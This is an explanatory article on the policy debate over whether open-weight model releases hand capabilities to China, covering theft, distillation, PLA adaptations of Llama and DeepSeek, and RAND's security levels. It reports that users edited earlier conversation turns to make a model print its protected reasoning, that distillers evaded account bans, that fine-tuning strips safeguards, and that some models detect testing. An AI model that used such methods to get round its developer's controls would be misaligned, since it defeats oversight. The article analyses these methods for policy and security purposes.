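# Chinese state theft arguments in the debate over releasing open-weight models

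## Open weights, closed weights and the five routes by which a capability can reach China

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download them and, with the model's design, run the model on their own machines. Critics argue that publishing a capable model's weights gives its capabilities to the Chinese state and Chinese firms. Defenders answer that China would steal or rebuild the model anyway, that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) can build strong models without theft, and that the critics' argument mainly protects companies that sell access to closed models.

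The dispute began over American releases. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the question. The resulting report from NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, was *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It names Meta, Google and Microsoft among the developers publishing weights, but no Chinese company, and concludes that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a capable reasoning model, and other Chinese releases followed. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and the debate in Washington was mostly about those. In July 2026 several American technology companies had signed an open letter against early restrictions,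 as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. The concern about an American release is that it might give China something it lacks, but China already has what a Chinese release contains, so the concern there is about its effects elsewhere.

### What publication changes

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The model's architecture determines which operations happen in which order, and the weights are the numbers used in them. During training, the developer's software runs the model on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). At one byte per weight,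 the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running the model takes far more computing power than a typical computer has.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights without paying to train it avoids most of the cost, unless they go on to use the model on an enormous scale. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

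A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Customers reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The developer can log or refuse each request, ban the account behind it, or switch the model off. According to Stanford HAI, a Commerce Department export-control order in 2026 forced the American developer Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline.

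Publishing the weights gives up all of these controls at once. Users can copy and share the file, and no one can recall the copies. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that can withdraw a file. Users can run the model on their own or rented machines, out of the developer's sight. They can also modify it by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples. This costs far less than training from scratch, and NTIA warns that it can strip out a model's safeguards. Closed models have weak safeguards too, since users find prompts that get round them, but a developer that learns of such a prompt can fix its hosted model, though not the copies of an open model on other people's disks. Some leverage remains over very large or heavily used models, because they tend to run in commercial data centres,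 which can be sent legal takedown requests.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model. James Landay of Stanford HAI calls this "open distribution". By his institute's preferred standard, a fully open-source model comes with its code, its tools, and either its training data or an auditable account of that data. The distinction matters to the argument about China because an ordinary open-weight release provides only the finished model, while a fully open-source release also discloses much of how it was made.

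### Five routes

Anyone who downloads released weights gets the whole working model and pays only for the hardware to run it. That cost varies widely, since some open-weight models need specialised machines and others fit on a personal device. The developer cannot exclude a particular class of downloader and will usually never learn who holds a copy.

Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without permission, by intrusion or through an insider. It gives the thief nearly the same thing as an open release. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The hard part is getting the copy, and the developer has a chance to prevent that. The file is huge, so copying it is easier to detect than copying a document. Most staff who use the model never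 need to read the full file, so the developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. Once the weights have been stolen, the developer is in no better position than if it had published them.

Know-how consists of the methods, data recipes and experience that a developer needs to train its next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that draws on the judgement of 20 experts, explains why know-how is hard to guard. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to slip out in conversation at a party. For language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that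 rate, one secret technique that halves it again is worth about eight months of the whole field's progress.

A thief may get such a secret for very little money but spend a lot to use it, because a training recipe is useless without chips, data and engineers. The developer may not notice the leak, since security systems don't detect an employee who talks too freely. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme, defending against the most capable states would require isolated facilities, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site.

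The case of Linwei Ding is an example of know-how theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets concerned the chips, network cards and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train and run AI models. The department's account does not mention any theft of weights.

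Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. To do it with a rival's model, a firm sends many prompts to the rival's hosted service, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

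Distillation through an API gives the recipient training data. The recipient still needs its own model worth training, and the result falls short of the teacher's full range of abilities. The newsletter post Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds two technical limits. The first is that APIs do not reveal enough for the original, stricter form of distillation, in which the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. (Anyone who holds the weights can compute those probabilities, so a download or a theft also makes the stricter form possible.) The second concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so the recipient must generate them with its own computing power. Distillation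 is still cheap for a firm short of chips, because the firm pays by the request and needs no large computing cluster to produce the data.

Developers can detect and hinder distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The attribution is Anthropic's own and rests on signs such as internet addresses, request metadata and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Bans had limited effect because the services that resold access replaced each banned account with a new one. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September 2026, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

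Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a more recent countermeasure, which protects the model's step-by-step reasoning, the output most useful for training a rival. Anthropic already encrypted this reasoning before sending it to customers, but some users had found that they could get the model to print it in readable text by editing earlier parts of a conversation. On its newest models, the service now rejects a request if the earlier messages no longer match the reasoning attached to them, unless the customer agrees to have that reasoning removed. Anthropic says it wants to make distillation harder. Interconnects doubts that anyone can prevent distillation altogether while the best models remain on sale through an API, and that seems right, because distillers want the same answers that paying customers do.

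Independent development is the expensive route, and the only one that leaves the recipient with both a finished model and the proven ability to make another. Once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given moment), reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from this point. Much of the knowledge is public, including the published research that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A developer can keep its newest methods secret, but it cannot stop a competent rival from rediscovering them. Governments can slow the rival down by restricting its access to chips.

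In practice, a firm can combine these routes. It might start from a downloaded model, distil a hosted one for a skill it lacks, and develop the rest through its own research.

### The finished model and the next one

A firm that obtains only the weights of a rival's best model can, from the first day, run the model, sell access to it, remove its safeguards and fine-tune it on its own data. It can also query the model without limit and train smaller models on the answers. But it lacks the training recipe, including which text the rival used and which it threw away, how it graded the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and which of its experiments failed. The weights do reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that writes good code can speed up the firm's own research. But when the rival releases its next model, the firm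 still has only the old one. To catch up, it has to download or steal the new weights, or do its own research.

If the firm has the recipe but not the weights, it has nothing to sell on the first day, and it must find the chips, data and engineers for a training run that may fail. If the run succeeds, the gain carries over to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have gained no usable model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

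So the claim that a release "gives China the capability" is true of the finished model but only partly true of the ability to build its successor. The finished model's value depends on who has it and what they use it for.

### Companies, the military and the security services

"China" in these arguments can mean a company such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. It can also mean the armed forces, or the security services, which gather intelligence and watch the population. A company competes for customers, so it soon falls behind if it stops at one finished model. A military or intelligence unit may need only a finished model that does a particular job and runs on its own computers, where no foreign firm can see the requests. These groups also use different methods. The intelligence agencies of large states excel at breaking into well-defended networks, whereas firms and universities carry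 out the distillation that Reuters and Anthropic describe.

People arguing about China often assume that a capability one of these actors obtains will reach another, without showing how. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. That is plausible, but the evidence in its post is about how three companies used its service, and includes no such transfer. The Chinese government documents in the AsiaOne report encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The Ding case has a more direct link to the state, because although Ding was founding a private start-up, the trial evidence showed that he also intended to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controls.

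The companies and the party leadership also do not always want the same thing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech as calling for both openness and control, with the balance still undecided, while Chinese firms continue to publish their weights.

Some routes don't require a company to hand anything to the state. An intelligence agency can steal weights or know-how, and a military laboratory can download a published model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to show how little a licence can enforce.

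## The argument that open release gives capabilities to China

The claim that an American developer gives China a capability by publishing weights has several parts, and people often cite evidence for one of them as if it supported the whole. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Chinese companies, military units or security services will obtain any weights that an American developer publishes.
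2. The weights will give them something that they lack and could not soon get in another way.
3. They can use it for military, surveillance or cyber purposes, or to save computing power, which American export controls have made scarce in China.
4. The resulting harm is greater than the benefit of publishing.

The conclusion that the developer should keep the weights closed depends on all four premises. Slogans such as the investor Vinod Khosla's comparison with the Manhattan Project assume all four.

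### NTIA's reasoning and the marginal-effect test

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's July 2024 report, gives the fullest official version of the argument. At that time many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. A developer in what NTIA calls a "country of concern" could therefore take an American model instead of paying to train one, and spend the savings on products and marketing. Its engineers could study the model for clues about architecture and training methods. The country's government could move subsidies from training to talent or other technologies. Its military could run the model on an isolated network, and NTIA lists target recognition, combat simulation, signal jamming and drone swarms among the possible uses.

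NTIA also argues that releasing model weights could weaken US chip controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to slow the development of military AI. NTIA reasons that a country with access to published weights would need to invest less in hardware to get a model of similar quality.

Even so, NTIA did not recommend restrictions, because it considered the marginal effect of a release rather than whether China could benefit from it. The marginal effect is what the release adds beyond what the recipient already has or would soon get without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), published four months earlier, had proposed a similar standard for misuse in general. It compares open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search, and finds the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse.

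In its own version of the test, NTIA counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for a model with published weights than for a comparable closed model.
- It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what already published weights make possible.

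The last condition is included because a restriction works best on models that are still unreleased. Suppose a military unit wants a model to summarise foreign news, and a model that anyone can download already does this well. Releasing another model of the same quality gives that unit nothing new, however useful the summaries are. If the new model does the job better, its release adds only the improvement.

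The argument about China needs a wider baseline than NTIA's conditions provide. A Chinese unit's alternative may be a closed Chinese model, or one that a Chinese firm will finish in a few months, and NTIA's conditions include neither. NTIA acknowledges the problem. It calls the added risk to military and intelligence research "unknown" and says that the trade-off between using American open models and relying on domestic research is uncertain and varies by country.

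NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but it did not find that release was safe. It warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. It also noted that most research examines models that are already public, so proof that a release is dangerous may come only after the release. It recommended that the government monitor particular risks, set thresholds in advance, and consider restrictions if a model crossed them. Among other things, it wanted the government to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one.

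### Access to the weights

The easiest part of the argument to establish is that Chinese actors will obtain published weights. The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025) reports that when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open models, at the time mostly Meta's Llama. Chinese military researchers also downloaded Llama, despite its licence.

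Keeping a model closed does not keep out every hostile user. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT in their operations. NTIA noted that these hackers had chosen a closed model although open ones were available, but OpenAI pointed out that it could cut them off only because the model was closed.

### What Llama gave Chinese companies

It is much less clear whether the weights gave Chinese companies something they lacked. The best-known case is Yi, a model from 01.AI, a start-up that the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023. That November, TechNode (2023) reported that a developer had found Yi to have "exactly" the same structure as Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. The developer had raised the matter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where 01.AI agreed to restore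 Llama's names. The company also admitted an "oversight", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*.

In February 2024 the *New York Times* wrote that some of the technology in Yi came from Llama and that 01.AI had built on it by training the system with new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion and that 01.AI had done nothing unusual.

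EleutherAI seems to have the stronger argument. A company that copies Llama's architecture gets a proven design and can use software others have written for it, but it must still train its own model. Even the developer who had complained said that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data. Yi is therefore good evidence that a published American design saved a Chinese firm some engineering work, but it does little to show that American weights spared the firm the cost of training.

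This weakens NTIA's point about chip controls, because NTIA's source for it is the same *New York Times* article. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA cites a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which said that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's architecture and training process to train their own models to a similar standard. That is a transfer of know-how, and a rule that only stopped Meta from publishing weights would still have allowed it to publish the research paper describing the first Llama.

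In any case, Chinese companies no longer have to look abroad for a free model to build on. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and Stanford HAI now describes Chinese open-weight models as unavoidable in the global market. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives.

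### ChatBIT and other military projects

Downloaded weights probably mattered more to people who could not have trained a large model themselves, such as researchers at military institutes. The best-documented example is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, says the team included researchers from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They wanted a model that could process intelligence and answer questions for commanders.

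They started from a Llama model with 13 billion weights, though accounts differ on which one. Reuters says it was Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2, but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the original Llama. Either way, the model was small, and Meta had released better ones by the time the paper came out.

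The researchers fine-tuned Meta's model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models, and questioned what the team had achieved. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trillions of tokens are used in the first stage of training, which Meta had already paid for. If anything, the small dataset shows how much work the researchers saved by downloading the model. Pineau was right, though, that a dataset of this size gives no reason to think the result was impressive.

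ChatBIT's results were less impressive than they sounded. Reuters reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung explains that the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, another derivative of Llama, and that the 90 per cent figure was an earlier claim about Vicuna. The researchers scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue will tend to reproduce military phrasing, so it may score well on these measures without being much more accurate.

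In one of the team's examples, ChatBIT accurately described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. Together, the results support the modest conclusion that fine-tuning made a small model better at military questions than a similar model without such training.

Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They warned in their paper that existing language models invent too many facts for direct use in intelligence work based on public sources, according to Haver's (2025) *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security firm Recorded Future.

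Meta's public policy director said that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke the company's rules, which was true but had no practical effect. A spokesperson added that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. But China's total investment doesn't show whether the model made a difference to these researchers, which depends on whether they had another one to use.

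For Chinese military intelligence work, Llama seems to have been one convenient option among several. In October 2024 a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, applied for a patent on an intelligence model built from ChatGLM, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Two months later the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a tool that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. Its first-named inventor was Geng Guotong, who had also worked on ChatBIT. The application mentions Llama and BLOOM, another foreign open model, alongside the Chinese model families ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan.

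Cheung describes other projects that used Llama:

- Researchers at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC had Llama 2 choose the settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program reacted to the opponent's moves. In their simulation the combination raised the reward score, their measure of successful jamming, by about 25 to 31 per cent.
- A Norinco institute explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated forces in military exercises.
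- Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying ways to summarise reports and classify incidents with Llama-based models.

Papers, a simulation and local studies show that Chinese institutions can adapt an open model to military and police work, but not that any unit fights or gathers intelligence better as a result. They therefore do not establish Cheung's conclusion that adaptations of this kind are improving China's national defence.

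### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its name began to appear regularly in the PLA's public procurement notices. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices over six months of 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the platform each day, but DeepSeek stood out among the AI models named. In a smaller sample of tenders, Reuters found a dozen that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

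The notices cover a wide range of tasks. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths, and another for software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted DeepSeek in a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

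More recent records appear in a joint congressional report that IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. In October 2024, before R1 existed, the PLA was already asking for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request issued in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and the MiniMax models, and required all four to work on an internal network with no internet connection. (The report also cites a notice for a cyber range that uses the same two phrases as the Anhui one, so the two may concern a single project.)

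PLA researchers cited by Jamestown favor DeepSeek because, they say, it needs less computing power than rival models and runs on Huawei's chips. They also value "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. The State Department says that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military, but a military unit that can download the weights doesn't need the company's help.

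Some PLA experts also complain of unstable outputs, including overly aggressive target assignment. Others say that DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 would suit them better. V3 and R1 are the same size, which is a reason to read some of this literature with caution. Police forces mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents.

Claims about performance are also hard to check. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours, but Reuters could not verify this. Haver points out that sellers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate. A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether it received the product or found it useful.

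### Whether American releases still matter to the PLA

The move to Chinese models does show that an ordinary American release now adds very little to China's capabilities. If a new American open model is no better than DeepSeek or Qwen, the PLA already has a substitute that works well in Chinese and isn't politically embarrassing to use. This also applies to cyber operations. In the foreword to the congressional report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee cite an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An American release would have to be better than Zhipu's model at this to give Chinese hackers anything new.

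An American release could still matter. The PLA has been choosing among the models it can download, which have not included the most capable American ones. Its researchers seem to want what those models can do. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems.

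In one case, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model inside military networks. With GPT-3.5's weights, they could have run the American model on those networks directly.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. GPT-3.5 was an old model by the time the paper came out in 2025, and another case involves Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. Some of the other projects distilled an image-processing or target-recognition model to fit on military hardware, which need not involve an American language model. The review shows that military researchers have found the outputs of American models useful, but it provides less evidence of how much they would gain from the best American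 models of late 2026.

The PLA might also pass over a better American model because it prefers domestic technology, though that preference has not stopped it from seeking American chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications over two years from a PLA university and a group of sanctioned universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Models may be more politically sensitive than chips because they produce text that can express political views. Haver cites researchers at a Chinese police university who warned that careless use of ChatGPT in intelligence work could spread "Western capitalist values."

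A model with a Chinese name can also be built on American weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek had earlier released a model of that size, which it made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it was using modified American weights.

The same request shows the limits of the argument about computing power. Published weights save the chips that a training run would have used, but they don't reduce the number needed to run the model. They may increase demand for those chips by giving more units a model worth running. A military that never planned to train its own large model saves little on training in practice. A company may save more if the American model is good enough to replace a training run it would otherwise have paid for.

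### The benefits of release, and the fact that it is permanent

Even if open release helps China, that gain has to be weighed against the benefits to others. NTIA expects American open models to strengthen ties with allies, and lists South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as supporters of open-model development. Developing countries with access to a good American model may rely less on models from countries of concern, and wide use of American models abroad would help the United States influence technical standards. For defence, NTIA points mainly to cybersecurity. An organisation can adapt an open model to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and defenders can rehearse attacks with the same models their opponents use.

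These benefits are as hard to measure as the harms, and NTIA presents most of them as possibilities. The gain to the American military may be smaller than it seems, because the Pentagon can negotiate with an American developer to run a closed model on its own isolated networks, which the PLA cannot do. Openness is most helpful to organisations without that bargaining power, including many universities, small companies and smaller allies. The House committees are deeply suspicious of Chinese models, but they found that American businesses were adopting them because they lacked a competitive domestic option, so the committees want the United States to build an open-weight alternative.

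Critics of release reply that when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, developers have reason to wait, because they can publish closed weights later but cannot take back published ones. This argument does not depend on measuring the benefits of release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that comparing a model with others on the day of release is not enough to judge its risk, because users may later weaken its safeguards through fine-tuning and some newer models can detect when they are being tested. It recommends setting triggers for further evaluation.

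Waiting may also do permanent harm. Foreign companies that build products on Qwen this year may not switch when an American model arrives, and NTIA warns that restrictions could push investment and talent to more permissive countries. The permanence of a release matters only to the extent that the weights contain something the recipient lacks. The PLA can keep its copies of the 2023 Llama models forever, but it has had little reason to use them since better Chinese models appeared. The case for waiting is strongest for an American model that is well ahead of anything China can download, steal or build.

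## The reply that China would steal closed weights anyway

Many defenders of open release think Chinese spies can copy the weights of closed models. If so, keeping a model closed does not withhold it from China, and the developer accepts the drawbacks of secrecy for little benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, each made a well-known version of this argument in 2024.

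### Andreessen and Zuckerberg

Andreessen's version came out of an argument on the social network X in March 2024, described in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024). Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its founding agreement. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla asked in reply whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project.

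Andreessen took the comparison literally and argued that a project of that kind would need vetted staff, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. He said OpenAI instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and that Chinese agents could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. His "own assumption" was that China had fully penetrated every such American lab and was downloading all its research and code each night.

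Andreessen gave no evidence for the assumption in his thought experiment. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he went on to conclude that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, and then wrote that every part of this was absurd. He argued that AI is mathematics rather than a nuclear weapon, and that companies should be free to pursue it without a state takeover. So he was rejecting the comparison and the nationalisation, but probably not his low opinion of OpenAI's security. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Khosla also accepted that the leading labs needed better protection, with government help.

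Andreessen was talking about know-how, in the form of research and code, but Zuckerberg applied the argument to weights. In July 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1, he published an essay defending open release. He wrote that China is good at espionage, that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy, and that most technology companies are far from having the security to prevent it. In a passage quoted by Time, he wrote that closing American models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He expected that closing them would leave the leading models with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

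Zuckerberg added that closed development might cost the United States its lead altogether. That is a separate argument and would stand even if nobody ever stole a model. (He returned to the case for spreading AI widely in a 14-page essay in August 2026, as Reuters reported.)

As a case for publishing weights, the reply needs three premises:

1. Chinese intelligence can easily steal the weights of a closed model.
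2. It would do so soon after the developer finishes the model.
3. A stolen copy is as useful to China as a published one.

If all three are true, publishing the weights gives China nothing it would not have stolen anyway, however capable the model is. But if theft is hard, slow or less useful than a download, keeping the weights closed has some effect, and the remaining question is how large it is.

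### Moving 810 gigabytes

The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, normally stored at two bytes each, for a total of 810 gigabytes. That fits on a one-terabyte thumb drive, so Zuckerberg was right about the size.

The thief still has to plug the drive into a machine that holds the weights. Under the second of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024, a developer already keeps the weights on servers and never on staff laptops. Andreessen's bribed cleaner is a realistic way in, since RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. But controlling a laptop gives the attacker only what is stored on it and whatever its owner can access from it. The attacker usually still has to reach the servers and then send the weights out over the network.

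There are eight bits in a byte, so 810 gigabytes is 6,480 gigabits, which takes 1.8 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, a hundred times slower, it takes 7.5 days. The table also includes a compressed copy of the same model, which is somewhat less accurate because each weight is rounded to half a byte, and Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3, at one byte per weight.

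| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, compressed | about 203 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days | 75 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 6.2 hours | 26 days | 259 days |

This is why security engineers care about limits on outgoing data. A thief with a fast connection can finish in one night, before anyone reads the logs. If the servers holding the weights can send out only 10 megabits per second, the thief has to keep an unusual transfer running unnoticed for a week. RAND wants hardware to enforce such limits, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

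The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A rough example shows how both views can be reasonable. If one machine running the model produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it needs to send out only 8 kilobytes a second. Stealing the 810 gigabytes at that rate would take more than three years. But a popular service runs on many machines, and a thief who could hide pieces of the file in the output of a thousand of them would have all of it in about 28 hours. The developer also has to move its own weights between data centres, and can't do that over a slow connection.

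### RAND's five security levels

A developer has to control more than outgoing data. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, extortion and armed break-in. The team then defined its five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

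| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
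| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's judgement on SL5, its top security level, supports Zuckerberg. In 2024 it wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A commercial model has to be connected to the internet so that customers can use it.

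But SL5 is the defence against the handful of operations that a leading state treats as its highest priorities. The same state runs many more routine operations (more than a hundred a year, in RAND's definition of SL4), and SL4 should stop most of those. So how easy theft is depends on the developer's security and how badly China wants that particular model. Stealing from a developer at SL2 does seem easy, because the developer has not prepared for a dishonest employee. At SL4, China would probably have to use one of its best operations, which it could not then use on another target.

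RAND did not say which level each company had reached, but it reported that many organisations already had much of what the lower levels require. Its experts disagreed most about defending against the most capable attackers. Some believed that the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Zuckerberg's premise is close to the second view, which people who know the subject take seriously but have not agreed on.

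### The public record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, cases in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These leaks became known because the weights appeared online, but an intelligence service that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the weights secret.

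A theft could easily stay secret. SecurityWeek notes that an advanced attacker can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft might also tell only the government.

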